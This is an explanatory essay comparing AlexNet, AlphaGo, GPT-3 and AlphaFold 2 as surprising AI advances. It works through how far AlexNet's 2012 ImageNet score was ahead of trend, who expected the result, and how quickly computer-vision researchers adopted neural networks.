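# The 2012 deep learning breakthrough, AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 compared as AI surprises

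## Four AI results and how to measure a surprise

Between 2012 and 2020, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) produced four results that people still cite as evidence that the field moves in leaps. AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012. AlphaGo beat professional players of the board game Go in 2015 and 2016. GPT-3, a program that writes text, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, arrived in 2020. Each result surprised some people, though not always the same people or for the same reason.

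All four systems are neural networks or contain them. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. Training sets the weights automatically. The network makes a prediction about an example, and an algorithm calculates the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After millions of these adjustments, the predictions can become very good. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* put its growth at 300,000-fold between AlexNet and a 2017 successor of AlphaGo.

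Researchers compare systems over time with benchmarks, which are fixed tests with a score. A benchmark score measures performance on the test and is only indirect evidence of other abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model that gets 90% on a programming benchmark but may still be unable to build working software.

### The four results

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes AlexNet, the neural network they built at the University of Toronto and entered in that year's ImageNet contest. Its task was to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. Other researchers noticed both the size of its lead and its method. According to the University of Toronto's *Neural net behind Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize to be preserved*, very few machine-learning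 researchers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all of them did afterwards.

Go is a board game in which a player typically has about 250 legal moves per turn, so there are far too many possible sequences of moves for a computer to search them all. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, built AlphaGo, which defeated the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. The surprise was how early AlphaGo beat a professional. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* that people had believed such a win was at least a decade away.

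GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. People were struck by its range, since it could translate, answer questions or do arithmetic after reading a few examples, without further training.

AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its chemical building blocks. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe this problem as open for more than 50 years. DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a blind contest held every two years. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who helped to judge the entries, recall in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* how a fellow assessor, Nick Grishin, reacted before the judges had been told whose predictions they were looking at. He said the group had either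 "cheated somehow" or was close to solving the problem.

### Ahead of trend and unexpected are different things

A discontinuity is a result well above the earlier trend. Surprise depends on what people expected, so people can expect a discontinuity or be surprised by a result that fits the trend.

The intercontinental missile is a good example of a huge but predictable jump. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looked at the fastest way to get a weapon across the Atlantic. Until 1957 that was an aeroplane. Then the Soviet Union tested its R-7 missile, and the shortest delivery time between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes, equivalent to hundreds of years of progress at the old rate. But a missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to launch at about 7,000 knots to get across at all. Any rocket that could make the crossing was therefore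 bound to beat the aeroplane record by a wide margin. Rocket speeds had been rising faster than aeroplane speeds for some time, and anyone plotting both could have forecast the jump.

GPT-3, by contrast, was predictable on some measures. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* places its training compute on a trend that OpenAI had published two years earlier. Its average error at predicting text was also foreseeable, because that error falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as developers add compute, data and weights. Individual skills were less predictable. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) give the example of three-digit addition, which the small versions of GPT-3 almost never got right and the largest version usually did. They compare a single task, which is a tiny part of everything the model predicts, to one day's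 weather, which is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. They add that some abilities stay unknown until a user happens to type in the right request. Those abilities had no earlier trend to compare them with.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the common point that extending a trend line assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a break. That is true of the line that breaks, but the missile case suggests that a second line, running underneath and rising faster, can sometimes be used to predict the break.

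### Years ahead of trend

The research group AI Impacts (2019) needed a way to compare jumps in things as unlike as bridges and explosives, and settled on years. The calculation takes the improvement since the last record, converts it into years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracts the time that really passed:

years ahead of trend = (new score − previous best) ÷ yearly rate − years elapsed

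Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises by 2 points a year and has reached 60. A year later, a new system scores 72. The 12-point gain would have taken 6 years at the old rate but took one, so the system is 5 years ahead of trend. If the record had instead stayed at 60 for six years before the same system appeared, the system would be 6 − 6 = 0 years ahead. The result might still feel like a leap to people used to the standstill, but it would only have returned the record to the old trend.

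AI Impacts calls a jump of ten years "substantial" and one of a hundred "large". Studies of recent AI apply the same idea but measure smaller jumps, in months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, were about 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The width of that interval matters as much as the estimate, since several choices made before the calculation can change the result a lot.

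How far ahead of trend a result appears depends on the scale used to measure progress. Suppose a system mislabels 40% of images, its successor a year later mislabels 32%, and the next year's system mislabels 16%. In percentage points, the error fell by 8 in the first year and 16 in the second, so the final system is 1 year ahead. On a logarithmic scale, where every halving of the error counts the same, it is about 2 years ahead. Measured by images per mistake (one divided by the error rate), it is 4 years ahead. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* applied the same three scales to the real 2012 result and got 3, 4 and 6 years. The group reasonably finds the raw percentage the least plausible of the three, because going from 50% wrong to 49% should be easier than halving an error of 2%.

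The assumed shape of the trend can matter even more. The steamship *Great Eastern* seems to have weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was roughly 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But Grace noticed that warships of the period, which she used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been growing along a steeper curve that goes to infinity at a definite date. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

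A long record helps to settle which curve is right, but AI benchmarks rarely have one. The ImageNet contest had run only twice before AlexNet, and infinitely many curves pass through two points. Short records also make the yearly rate uncertain, and the formula divides by that rate. In the toy example, a true rate of 1 point a year instead of 2 would turn 5 years ahead into 11. AI Impacts handles this by judgment. It calls a jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from a well-established trend, and treats the rest as what sparse or noisy data would produce. Even so, the figures still vary. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes a jump of just over five years in computer chess in 2007, while Grace mentions a point four years ahead in 2008, and these are probably the same jump.

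Benchmarks also have ceilings. If the previous best is 96 out of 100 and scores rise by 2 a year, a perfect score is only 1 year ahead of the trend, however good the system is. Epoch AI had this problem when it compared Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two were hard to tell apart on hacking tests that both had nearly maxed out, but newer, harder tests separated them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) develops one remedy, which is to combine many benchmarks into a single scale of capability and draw the trend on that. This doesn't help when the tests themselves change. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the records behind current forecasts, found that new versions of a benchmark did not always keep the old scale and that testing procedures shifted. The older contests have a mild form of this problem. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition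 Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report that the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, one of only two contest years before AlexNet.

Just before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage (2016) argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* against calling AlphaGo a jump without first adjusting for hardware, data and effort. DeepMind had used far more computing power and a much larger team than any earlier Go project, and on its most modest hardware the program was only slightly stronger than its rivals. *Continuity Assumptions* makes the similar point that the jump looks much less pronounced when playing strength is plotted against the amount of learning instead of calendar time.

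Whether to adjust depends on what one wants to know. The unadjusted figure shows how much the state of the art improved, which is what affects a Go professional or a government. An adjusted figure is more useful for judging whether the ideas were better or somebody just spent more. It also helps in judging how foreseeable the result was, because a person who knew the budget would have had less reason to be surprised. Both figures are worth having, but comparing an adjusted one for AlphaGo with an unadjusted one for AlexNet would be misleading.

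### Who expected it

The question of whether a result was expected needs a separate answer for each of three groups, because they know different things. Builders made the system, field specialists worked on the same problem elsewhere, and outside observers include forecasters, companies, governments, the press and the public. Before the Lee Sedol match, for example, Brundage had to extrapolate from a published chart of AlphaGo's strength on different hardware, while Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, could look up how the current program did against the one that had beaten Fan Hui. Brundage sensibly treated Hassabis's apparent confidence as evidence.

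Forecasts written down beforehand are better evidence than recollections because of hindsight bias, in which people's memories of their own judgments tend to drift towards what turned out to be true. Psychologists test for it by collecting an answer, revealing the truth and then asking people to recall their original answer. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* illustrates the method with the number of muscles people use for talking. Someone might guess 30, learn that the answer is 72, and later remember having guessed more than 30. The bias appears even when experimenters tell people to ignore what they have learned. *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?* sets out one explanation, which is that people rebuild the old judgment by starting from the known outcome and don't adjust far enough away from it.

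The evidence is mixed on whether recollections understate surprise. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable after it happened than before. So a specialist might misremember a sceptical forecast as a hopeful one and still sincerely report that nobody could have known.

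Statements made at the time also need some care. Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on when computers would master Go, so "a decade away" reflects some people's views, not a poll. By contrast, an extrapolation from 2011 missed by only one year. Forecasts like this, with a number and a method, are the best evidence, and a specialist's passing remark to a journalist is much weaker. A researcher's silence is very weak evidence of what they expected, since most never published a prediction.

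### How quickly others responded

Response time, measured in months, is a check on what people say about their surprise, because changing a research programme takes more effort than giving a quote. It has three parts: how long until an independent group matched the result, how long until most of the field adopted the method, and how long until companies, governments or the press acted on it. Press coverage takes little effort, so it shows little more than attention. Buying a start-up or redirecting a laboratory is stronger evidence, because the company is risking money on the result's importance.

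The count has to begin when the result became public, which can be well after the event. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, but DeepMind didn't announce it until January 2016. The CASP assessors were already puzzling over AlphaFold 2's entries in August 2020, months before the contest's results came out.

Contests also limit how precisely we can time a response. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of ImageNet entries in 2013 used the same kind of network as AlexNet. That means adoption among contestants took a year or less, but an annual contest cannot show whether it took three months or eleven. CASP, held every two years, is even less precise. Rivals who are slow to match a result may also have been convinced by it but lacked the means to repeat it. Ganguli and colleagues list high costs and access to engineering talent among the barriers to building large language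 models, so a group that fully believed the GPT-3 paper could still have lacked the money to repeat the work.

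## How far the 2012 ImageNet winner was ahead of trend

AlexNet's winning score was roughly three to six years ahead of trend, although the trend is based on only two earlier contests. Most of that range comes from the choice of scale for measuring errors. A few other choices shift the estimate by another year or two.

### The contest and its earlier winners

The organisers gave every team the same set of about 1.2 million photographs to train on, sorted into 1,000 categories. The teams' programs then had to label new photographs, 150,000 of them in 2010 and 100,000 in each of the next four contests, with five guesses at each. According to the 2011 rules, programs got five guesses because a photograph often shows several objects but has only one official label, so a program with a single guess might name something that is in the photograph and still be marked wrong. The score, top-5 error,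 is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matches the label, so random guessing would score 99.5%.

The organisers also tried a score that counted only the first guess, and one that treated confusing two dog breeds as a smaller mistake than confusing a dog with a container ship. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, all three scores ranked the teams in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5 error.

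The winners of 2010 and 2011 relied on features that people had designed by hand. Their programs took many small patches of a photograph and described each one using a fixed procedure. A common procedure, SIFT, records the directions in which brightness changes within the patch. The program then combined the patch descriptions into one long list of numbers for the whole photograph. Finally, a simple classifier, the only part that learned from the labels, multiplied each number by a weight and added up the results to get a score for each category. The University of Oxford's 2012 entry also described photographs in this way. According to the team's summary on ImageNet, it joined two lists of about 135,000 numbers each for every photograph, one for SIFT and one for colour.

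A team from the electronics company NEC and two American universities won in 2010 with an error of 28.2%. Xerox's European research centre won in 2011 with 25.8%. Xerox had come second in 2010 with 33.6%, so its own error fell by almost 8 points in a year, while the record fell by only 2.4. Big improvements by a single team were normal in this contest, but 2012 was unusual because the record itself improved by a lot.

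AlexNet, which competed under the name SuperVision, used no hand-designed features. Krizhevsky and colleagues fed it raw pixels, and training set all of the roughly 60 million weights in its eight layers. The first five layers are convolutional. They apply the same small sets of weights at every position in the image, so the network can recognise a pattern wherever it appears. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. Many university laboratories could have afforded this hardware, so the lead did not depend on an unusual budget.

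### The arithmetic

AI Impacts measured the jump against the two earlier winners, and the sums are short enough to do by hand. In percentage points, the winning error fell by 2.4 between 2010 and 2011 and by 9.4 between 2011 and 2012. At 2.4 points a year, a fall of 9.4 takes 3.9 years. It took one, so AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead. The other two scales work the same way:

| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain 2010–11 | Gain 2011–12 | Years ahead |
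|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 ÷ 2.4 − 1 = 2.9 |
| Halvings of the error, log₂(1 ÷ error) | 1.826 | 1.955 | 2.608 | 0.128 | 0.654 | 0.654 ÷ 0.128 − 1 = 4.1 |
| Images per mistake, 1 ÷ error | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 2.22 ÷ 0.33 − 1 = 5.7 |

These round to AI Impacts' 3, 4 and 6 years. Extending the trend by one year gives nearly the same 2012 error on all three scales (23.4%, 23.6% and 23.8%), and AlexNet beat each forecast by about 7 points. The scales differ more in how long the older methods would have needed to reach AlexNet's 16.4%. In percentage points, the trend falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero error before the end of 2022. On the other two scales, each further point takes longer than the last, so the older methods would have reached 16.4% later.

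The choice of scale also limits how large a jump can be. In percentage points, even a program that labelled every photograph correctly in 2012 would have been only 9.75 years ahead of trend (25.8 ÷ 2.4 − 1). AlexNet therefore could not have reached ten years, the threshold in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which compares jumps across many technologies. To reach it on the other scales, AlexNet would have needed an error of about 9.7% (logarithmic) or about 13.3% (images per mistake). Those scores were conceivable, though AlexNet fell short of them. This is another reason to give the 3-year figure less weight than the other two.

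### Which AlexNet score to count

Many accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3%, and others give 16.4%. Both are official results from the contest. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained five similar networks on the supplied photographs and averaged their predictions, which gave 16.4%. For their other entry, they added two networks that they had first trained on a much larger ImageNet collection, with 15 million images in 22,000 categories, and then adjusted to the contest's 1,000 categories. Averaging all seven gave 15.3%.

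The 16.4% figure is the right one for a trend because the 2010 and 2011 scores also come from programs that used only the supplied photographs. Using 15.3% would increase the lead by half a year to a year and a half, depending on the scale, but part of that increase would be due to extra data.

A single AlexNet network had an error rate of 18.2%, which was 2.2 to 3.9 years ahead of trend. Judging AlexNet by one network would be unfair, since the 2010 winner combined six models and the 2012 runner-up added up the scores of several classifiers. But the single-network figure helps show how much of the lead came from the new kind of program rather than from running several copies, which anyone could do.

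### Problems with a two-point trend

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* rules out measuring a jump with fewer than two earlier results, because there is then no trend to compare it with. AlexNet had exactly two, making it the first ImageNet winner that could be measured this way. Its measured lead therefore depends heavily on the single difference of 2.4 points between those two results. Measured in percentage points, AlexNet would have been 6.8 years ahead of trend if the true rate of progress had been 1.2 points a year, and 1.6 years ahead if it had been 3.6.

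The changing categories are a bigger problem for comparing years than chance in the choice of test photographs. With 100,000 photographs, Russakovsky and colleagues calculate with 99.9% confidence that AlexNet's error was between 16.0% and 16.8%, and the runner-up's between 25.7% and 26.7%. The organisers replaced 321 categories in 2011 and swapped another 90 for dog breeds in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues still consider the years comparable, since the number of categories and the amount of data stayed about the same. But a slightly easier or harder set of categories could distort a yearly change as small as 2.4 points.

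The changing categories did not create the jump, because AlexNet was also well ahead on a single year's test. The organisers had released the labels for the 2010 test, and Krizhevsky and colleagues ran most of their experiments on it. On that test, the 2010 winner's error was 28.2%, the best result published since was 25.7%, and a single AlexNet scored 17.0%. If we treat each result as coming a year after the one before, AlexNet was 2.5, 3.5 or 4.8 years ahead on the three scales. These figures are a little lower than AI Impacts', but they are for one network, and they are higher than the 2.2, 2.9 and 3.9 years for a single network in the 2012 contest.

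In the same experiments, with only one guess per photograph, the three errors were 47.1%, 45.7% and 37.5%. The older methods had gained 1.4 points on this measure, so AlexNet's 8.2-point gain put it 4.9 to 6.4 years ahead of trend. Top-1 and top-5 error give noticeably different sizes for the jump, though they may rank teams in the same order.

### The gap to the runner-up

Another way to avoid relying on the weak trend is to compare AlexNet with the other 2012 entries, which were tested on the same photographs. The best of them, from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2%, so AlexNet made 37% fewer mistakes than its closest rival. The winners in 2010 and 2011 also had clear but smaller leads, with 16% and 17% fewer mistakes than the runners-up.

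AlexNet's lead was also broad. In ImageNet's analysis of the 2012 results, it did better than the Tokyo program on nearly all the categories. It was 52 percentage points more accurate on weasels, for example, while the Tokyo program's largest advantage, on fountains, was 6 points. Krizhevsky and colleagues found a similar lead on a much larger task with 10,184 categories. Their network's top-5 error was 40.9%, about a third lower than the best published result of 60.9%, although the teams had split the images into training and test sets differently.

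The evidence suggests that the 2012 test was harder than earlier ones, which may explain why the runner-up's 26.2% was slightly worse than the winning score of 2011. If the older methods had stalled instead, AlexNet would be more impressive, since the trend it beat would have been flattening. Xerox's team reported on ImageNet that better training had improved its results by about 2% on the practice images, yet its contest error rose from 25.8% in 2011 to 27.1% in 2012. A single AlexNet also did worse on the 2012 photographs (18.2%) than on those from 2010 (17.0%). Neither comparison is perfect, since Xerox may have changed other parts of its program.

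The 2013 contest is stronger evidence against a stall, because the organisers reused the 2012 test photographs. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists an entry from the National University of Singapore that used a traditional method and had an error of 22.4%. The Tokyo team, still using hand-designed features, cut its error from 26.2% to 24.4%. The lowest error from a traditional method therefore fell by 3.8 points in a year, compared with 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011. It might have fallen faster if so many teams had not switched to neural networks.

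At the 2010–11 rate of improvement, AlexNet's lead over the runner-up equalled 4.1, 5.2 or 6.9 years of progress on the three scales. At the rate the older methods improved between 2012 and 2013, it equalled 2.6, 3.0 or 3.5 years. Both programs competed in the same contest, so there are no elapsed years to subtract.

| How the jump is measured | Percentage points | Logarithm | Images per mistake |
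|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' comparison (16.4%) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| With extra training images (15.3%) | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| One network (18.2%) | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| One network on the 2010 test, five guesses | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| One network on the 2010 test, one guess | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Lead over runner-up, 2010–11 rate | 4.1 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Lead over runner-up, 2012–13 rate of older methods | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

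Every figure is above 2 years and almost all are below 7. Four years is a reasonable central estimate for comparison with other AI results. The last row deserves more weight than its place in the table suggests, because it is the only one that both uses a fixed test and includes AlexNet's averaging of five networks. However, nobody could have calculated it in 2012, so the AI Impacts comparison is still the relevant one for judging how far AlexNet departed from what people could have extrapolated then.

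### A single jump or a steeper trend

The winning entries' error rates kept falling quickly after 2012. The figures up to 2014 are from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the 2015 figure is from a chart by Kaiming He, whose team won that year.

| Year | Winner | Winning top-5 error (%) | Runner-up's error (%) | Fall from previous winner (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2 | 33.6 | – | – |
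| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8 | 31.0 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4 | 26.2 | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6 | – | 3.1 | 46% |

The share of errors removed is a better measure of progress than percentage points when error rates get this close to zero. In percentage points, 2012 stands out, because no later winner came close to its fall of 9.4. But repeating that fall in 2014 would have meant cutting the error from 11.7% to 2.3%, and in 2015 it was impossible, because the previous winner's error was already down to 6.7%. By share of errors removed, 2012 was ordinary compared with the years that followed, and both 2014 and 2015 were better. The exception was the slow progress between 2010 and 2011.

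If errors had kept falling by 9% a year, without AlexNet or anything like it, the 2015 winner would have had an error of about 18%. If AlexNet had been a one-off, after which errors went back to falling at that rate, the 2015 figure would have been about 12.6%. It was actually 3.6%, so the 2012 jump by itself accounts for less than half of the difference neural networks had made by 2015.

Part of the reason is that AlexNet was an early and fairly small example of its kind. Kaiming He's chart shows the winning networks growing from 8 layers in 2012 and 2013 to 22 in 2014 and 152 in 2015. Krizhevsky and colleagues had written that faster graphics cards and bigger datasets should be enough to improve their results. The contest also attracted more teams, with 36 in 2014 compared with 21 in the first three years combined. More competitors would probably have lowered the winning error somewhat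 faster with any method.

The later winners were much closer to trend than AlexNet, even though two of them removed a larger share of the errors, because the trend had changed. If a forecaster had calculated the average yearly rate of improvement since 2010 on the logarithmic scale and updated it after each contest, the winners of 2013, 2014 and 2015 would have been about 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 years ahead of the forecast, compared with 4.1 for AlexNet.

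At the end of 2012, no one could have told from the scores alone whether AlexNet was a single jump or the start of faster progress. AI Impacts' rule is to wait for two jumps in a row before treating a faster rate as the new trend. A forecaster who followed this rule strictly would have assumed the old rate for another year and predicted an error of about 15% for 2013. The winner's error that year was 11.7%.

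## Who expected the 2012 result and how quickly others responded

AlexNet surprised most computer vision researchers, but probably not the three people who built it. Google bought their company five months after they presented the result. Most rival teams had switched to their method by the next contest, though the general public barely noticed AlexNet.

### What the builders knew

Ilya Sutskever, a graduate student of Geoffrey Hinton's in Toronto, had the idea of training a neural network on ImageNet. He believed that networks would keep improving with more data, as Hsu (2025) recounts in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a history that Hinton checked for the Computer History Museum. In 2011 Sutskever persuaded another student, Alex Krizhevsky, to try it. Krizhevsky had already written software for training convolutional networks on graphics cards, using CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of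 images. He spent the next year adjusting and retraining the ImageNet version on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

Their experiments soon gave them better evidence than Sutskever's hunch. On the 2010 contest's test, their network made about a third fewer mistakes than the best published method. When they entered the 2012 contest, they very probably knew they would beat every published method, but they could not rule out that another team had made a similar advance and not published it.

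Krizhevsky and colleagues were less sure why their network worked. At the time, many neural-network researchers favoured unsupervised pre-training, in which a network first learns common patterns from unlabelled examples. Krizhevsky's team wrote that they expected pre-training to help and had left it out only to keep their experiments simple, but they won by a wide margin without it. In a prologue added in 2017, they stated the general principle that learning beats programming on complicated tasks if there is enough data and computation. The original paper is more cautious, so the prologue is weak evidence of how confident they were in 2012.

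### Speech recognition as an early sign

Hinton also had public evidence from speech recognition. The standard speech recognisers of the 2000s used a statistical method called the Gaussian mixture model to judge how well each short slice of a recording matched each possible speech sound. A deep neural network, one with many layers, could do the same job.

In 2009, Hinton's group tried deep networks on TIMIT, a small set of recordings used for testing new ideas. The result was only slightly better than the best rival system's, according to *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013). But researchers at Microsoft found that the two systems made very different mistakes, which encouraged them to study deep networks further. Hinton was more excited. In Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, he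 recalls that he told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia graphics cards, then asked the company for a free one and was turned down.

*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the results of later, larger tests by groups at Microsoft, Google and IBM. The error rates below are the share of words recognized incorrectly, except for Bing, where they are the share of sentences.

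| Task | Hours of training speech | Older method's error (%) | Deep network's error (%) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 | 16% |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard), first test | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 | 32% |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard), second test | 309 | 23.6 | 16.1 | 32% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 | 7% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0 (with more data) | 12.3 | 23% |
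| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 9% |

Seide, Li and Yu (2011) published the most striking result, on Switchboard, in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* the year before AlexNet. The older method needed 2,000 hours of speech and several systems working together to match their network's score on the first test. In the lecture *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Seide (2013) called the improvement from deep networks arguably the largest that any single technology had brought to the field.

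AlexNet made 37% fewer errors than its closest rival, and the gain on Switchboard had been nearly as large. If a vision researcher had assumed that deep networks would remove the same share of errors from images as from speech, the Switchboard result would have given a forecast of 17.4%, starting from the 2011 ImageNet winner's 25.8% error. That is close to AlexNet's 16.4%. The broadcast news result would have given 24.0%, slightly worse than extending the ImageNet trend. The speech results were therefore a good reason to take neural networks seriously, but researchers could not have used them to predict how large the jump would be.

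Earlier work in image recognition also showed signs of what was coming. A neural network set a record for reading handwritten digits in 2010, and *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* takes this as a sign that better use of hardware mattered more than better algorithms. In 2011, DanNet, a convolutional network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, won four image-recognition contests. Hsu notes that these contests used smaller image sets and changed few minds in computer vision.

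### What other vision researchers expected

Most vision researchers believed that people had to design a vision program by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators around the time of AlexNet. The stated reason was that the paper used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. LeCun had developed convolutional networks two decades earlier to read handwritten digits.

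Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was one of the sceptics, and he supports the winners' account. He wrote in 2017 that the mainstream of his field, himself included, had doubted that neural networks could compete with hand-designed features. He remembered telling Hinton that he would need results on the real-world images that vision researchers used. Those researchers dismissed the image collections on which networks already did well, such as CIFAR, as toys.

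Malik's admission is fairly strong evidence of surprise, because hindsight bias would have led him to remember expecting the result. His memory of the advice calls for a little more caution, because he likes to think the advice helped inspire AlexNet. If he remembers it correctly, he had said in advance what kind of evidence would change his mind.

Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, was betting on data and had hardly thought about neural networks. Understanding AI, drawing on her memoir, reports that a mentor warned her in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far". The contest attracted 11 teams in 2010 but only four in 2011, and neither winner improved much on existing work. Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too hard for the algorithms of the day. When the 2012 results came in, she was incredulous, because she and most of her colleagues thought of the neural network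 as a "dusty artifact". With a baby at home in California, she had planned to skip the workshop in Italy where the winners would present, but she changed her mind and made the twenty-hour journey.

LeCun came closest to predicting the result. In slides for a panel discussion in the late 2000s, he wrote that the field would converge on programs with several stages of features, and that the program would have to learn most of them. He was right, but he gave no date or error rate. He also expected a somewhat different training method. In the abstract of his talk at the 2012 conference in Florence, *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies* (2012), he said he would present several unsupervised algorithms for training such programs, while AlexNet learned entirely from labelled photographs.

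None of these people cites a forecast of the 2012 score written before the contest. Somebody may have made one, but without it nobody can measure how wrong the specialists were. "Surprise" here means that they remember doubting the whole approach, and there is no sign that they expected a particular score.

Specialists' choices before the contest support those memories of surprise. Only one of the six teams in 2012 entered a deep network. Any team that expected deep networks to win had good reason to enter one, although some may have lacked the skill to program graphics cards. This and the rejected paper are good evidence that most specialists were surprised, even without a recorded forecast.

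### The workshop in Florence

Krizhevsky presented the result in October 2012 to a packed room at the European Conference on Computer Vision. LeCun stood up afterwards and called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision", according to Understanding AI. Hsu reports that veteran vision researchers weren't convinced. Malik, who was there, remembered that the result impressed everyone but that people argued about how much it meant.

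He listed three doubts. The first was whether a network that could name the main object in a photograph would also be good at other tasks, such as object detection, which means finding and labelling every object in a scene. The second was whether other groups could repeat the result, or whether it depended on a fragile combination of settings. The third, a theoretical one, was that nobody could prove training would avoid getting stuck at a bad set of weights, where every small adjustment makes things worse even though a much better set exists.

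The 2012 contest had already provided some evidence on the first doubt through a second task, in which programs had to name the object and draw a box around it. AlexNet's team won that too, with an error of 34.2% against 50.0% for the University of Oxford, even though Russakovsky and colleagues judge that its method of placing the boxes was weaker than Oxford's. But the task used the same kind of photographs and gave programs five guesses, so a sceptic could reasonably ask for a harder test.

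Ross Girshick built R-CNN at Berkeley with Malik and two others. The program picks out regions of a photograph that might contain an object, then runs a network like AlexNet on each region. It achieved the best results yet on PASCAL VOC, a detection benchmark that vision researchers trusted. Malik wrote that this and similar work made the evidence "quite clear" within a year or two. There was still no convincing proof in 2017 that training would reliably find good weights, but by then few people in the field were waiting for one, because students and companies were getting good results in many different settings.

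### How quickly the field switched

By the 2013 contest, about a year after AlexNet's result, several groups had beaten its 16.4% error rate. Russakovsky and colleagues list errors of 11.7% for the start-up Clarifai, 13.6% for Andrew Howard Consulting, 15.2% for a team led by Adobe and 16.1% for one from Microsoft and the Harbin Institute of Technology. They name only one contributor for each of the first two entries, so a single researcher could now do better than the 2012 winners. It helped that Krizhevsky had published his code and that the hardware was cheap.

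Copying the method still took skill. A team from Saint Petersburg State University cited the AlexNet paper as a basis for its entry, but its error was 20.9%, worse than that of a single AlexNet network. Malik likewise described getting the training to work well as an art, though one people could learn.

In 2012, one of the six teams used deep convolutional networks. The organisers say that the "vast majority" of entries used them in 2013 and that "almost all" teams did in 2014, though they did not publish exact shares. Some of the change came from new teams, since the number entering rose from 6 to 24, but established groups switched as well. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman of Oxford had competed against AlexNet in 2012 with hand-designed features. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) reports that two years later they entered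 networks with up to 19 layers and came first in locating objects and second in naming them.

Object detection changed more slowly. The University of Amsterdam won the 2013 detection contest with a program that still relied on hand-designed features and used a neural network only to rescore its results. The best detection score almost doubled the following year.

The specialists had asked for results on realistic images, and most of them changed their methods within two years of seeing such results. The speed of the switch suggests that their doubts, though widespread, were not stubborn. Speech researchers took a little longer. The first result on TIMIT dates from 2009, and by late 2012 three major groups had reported gains on large tasks.

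### Companies, the press and governments

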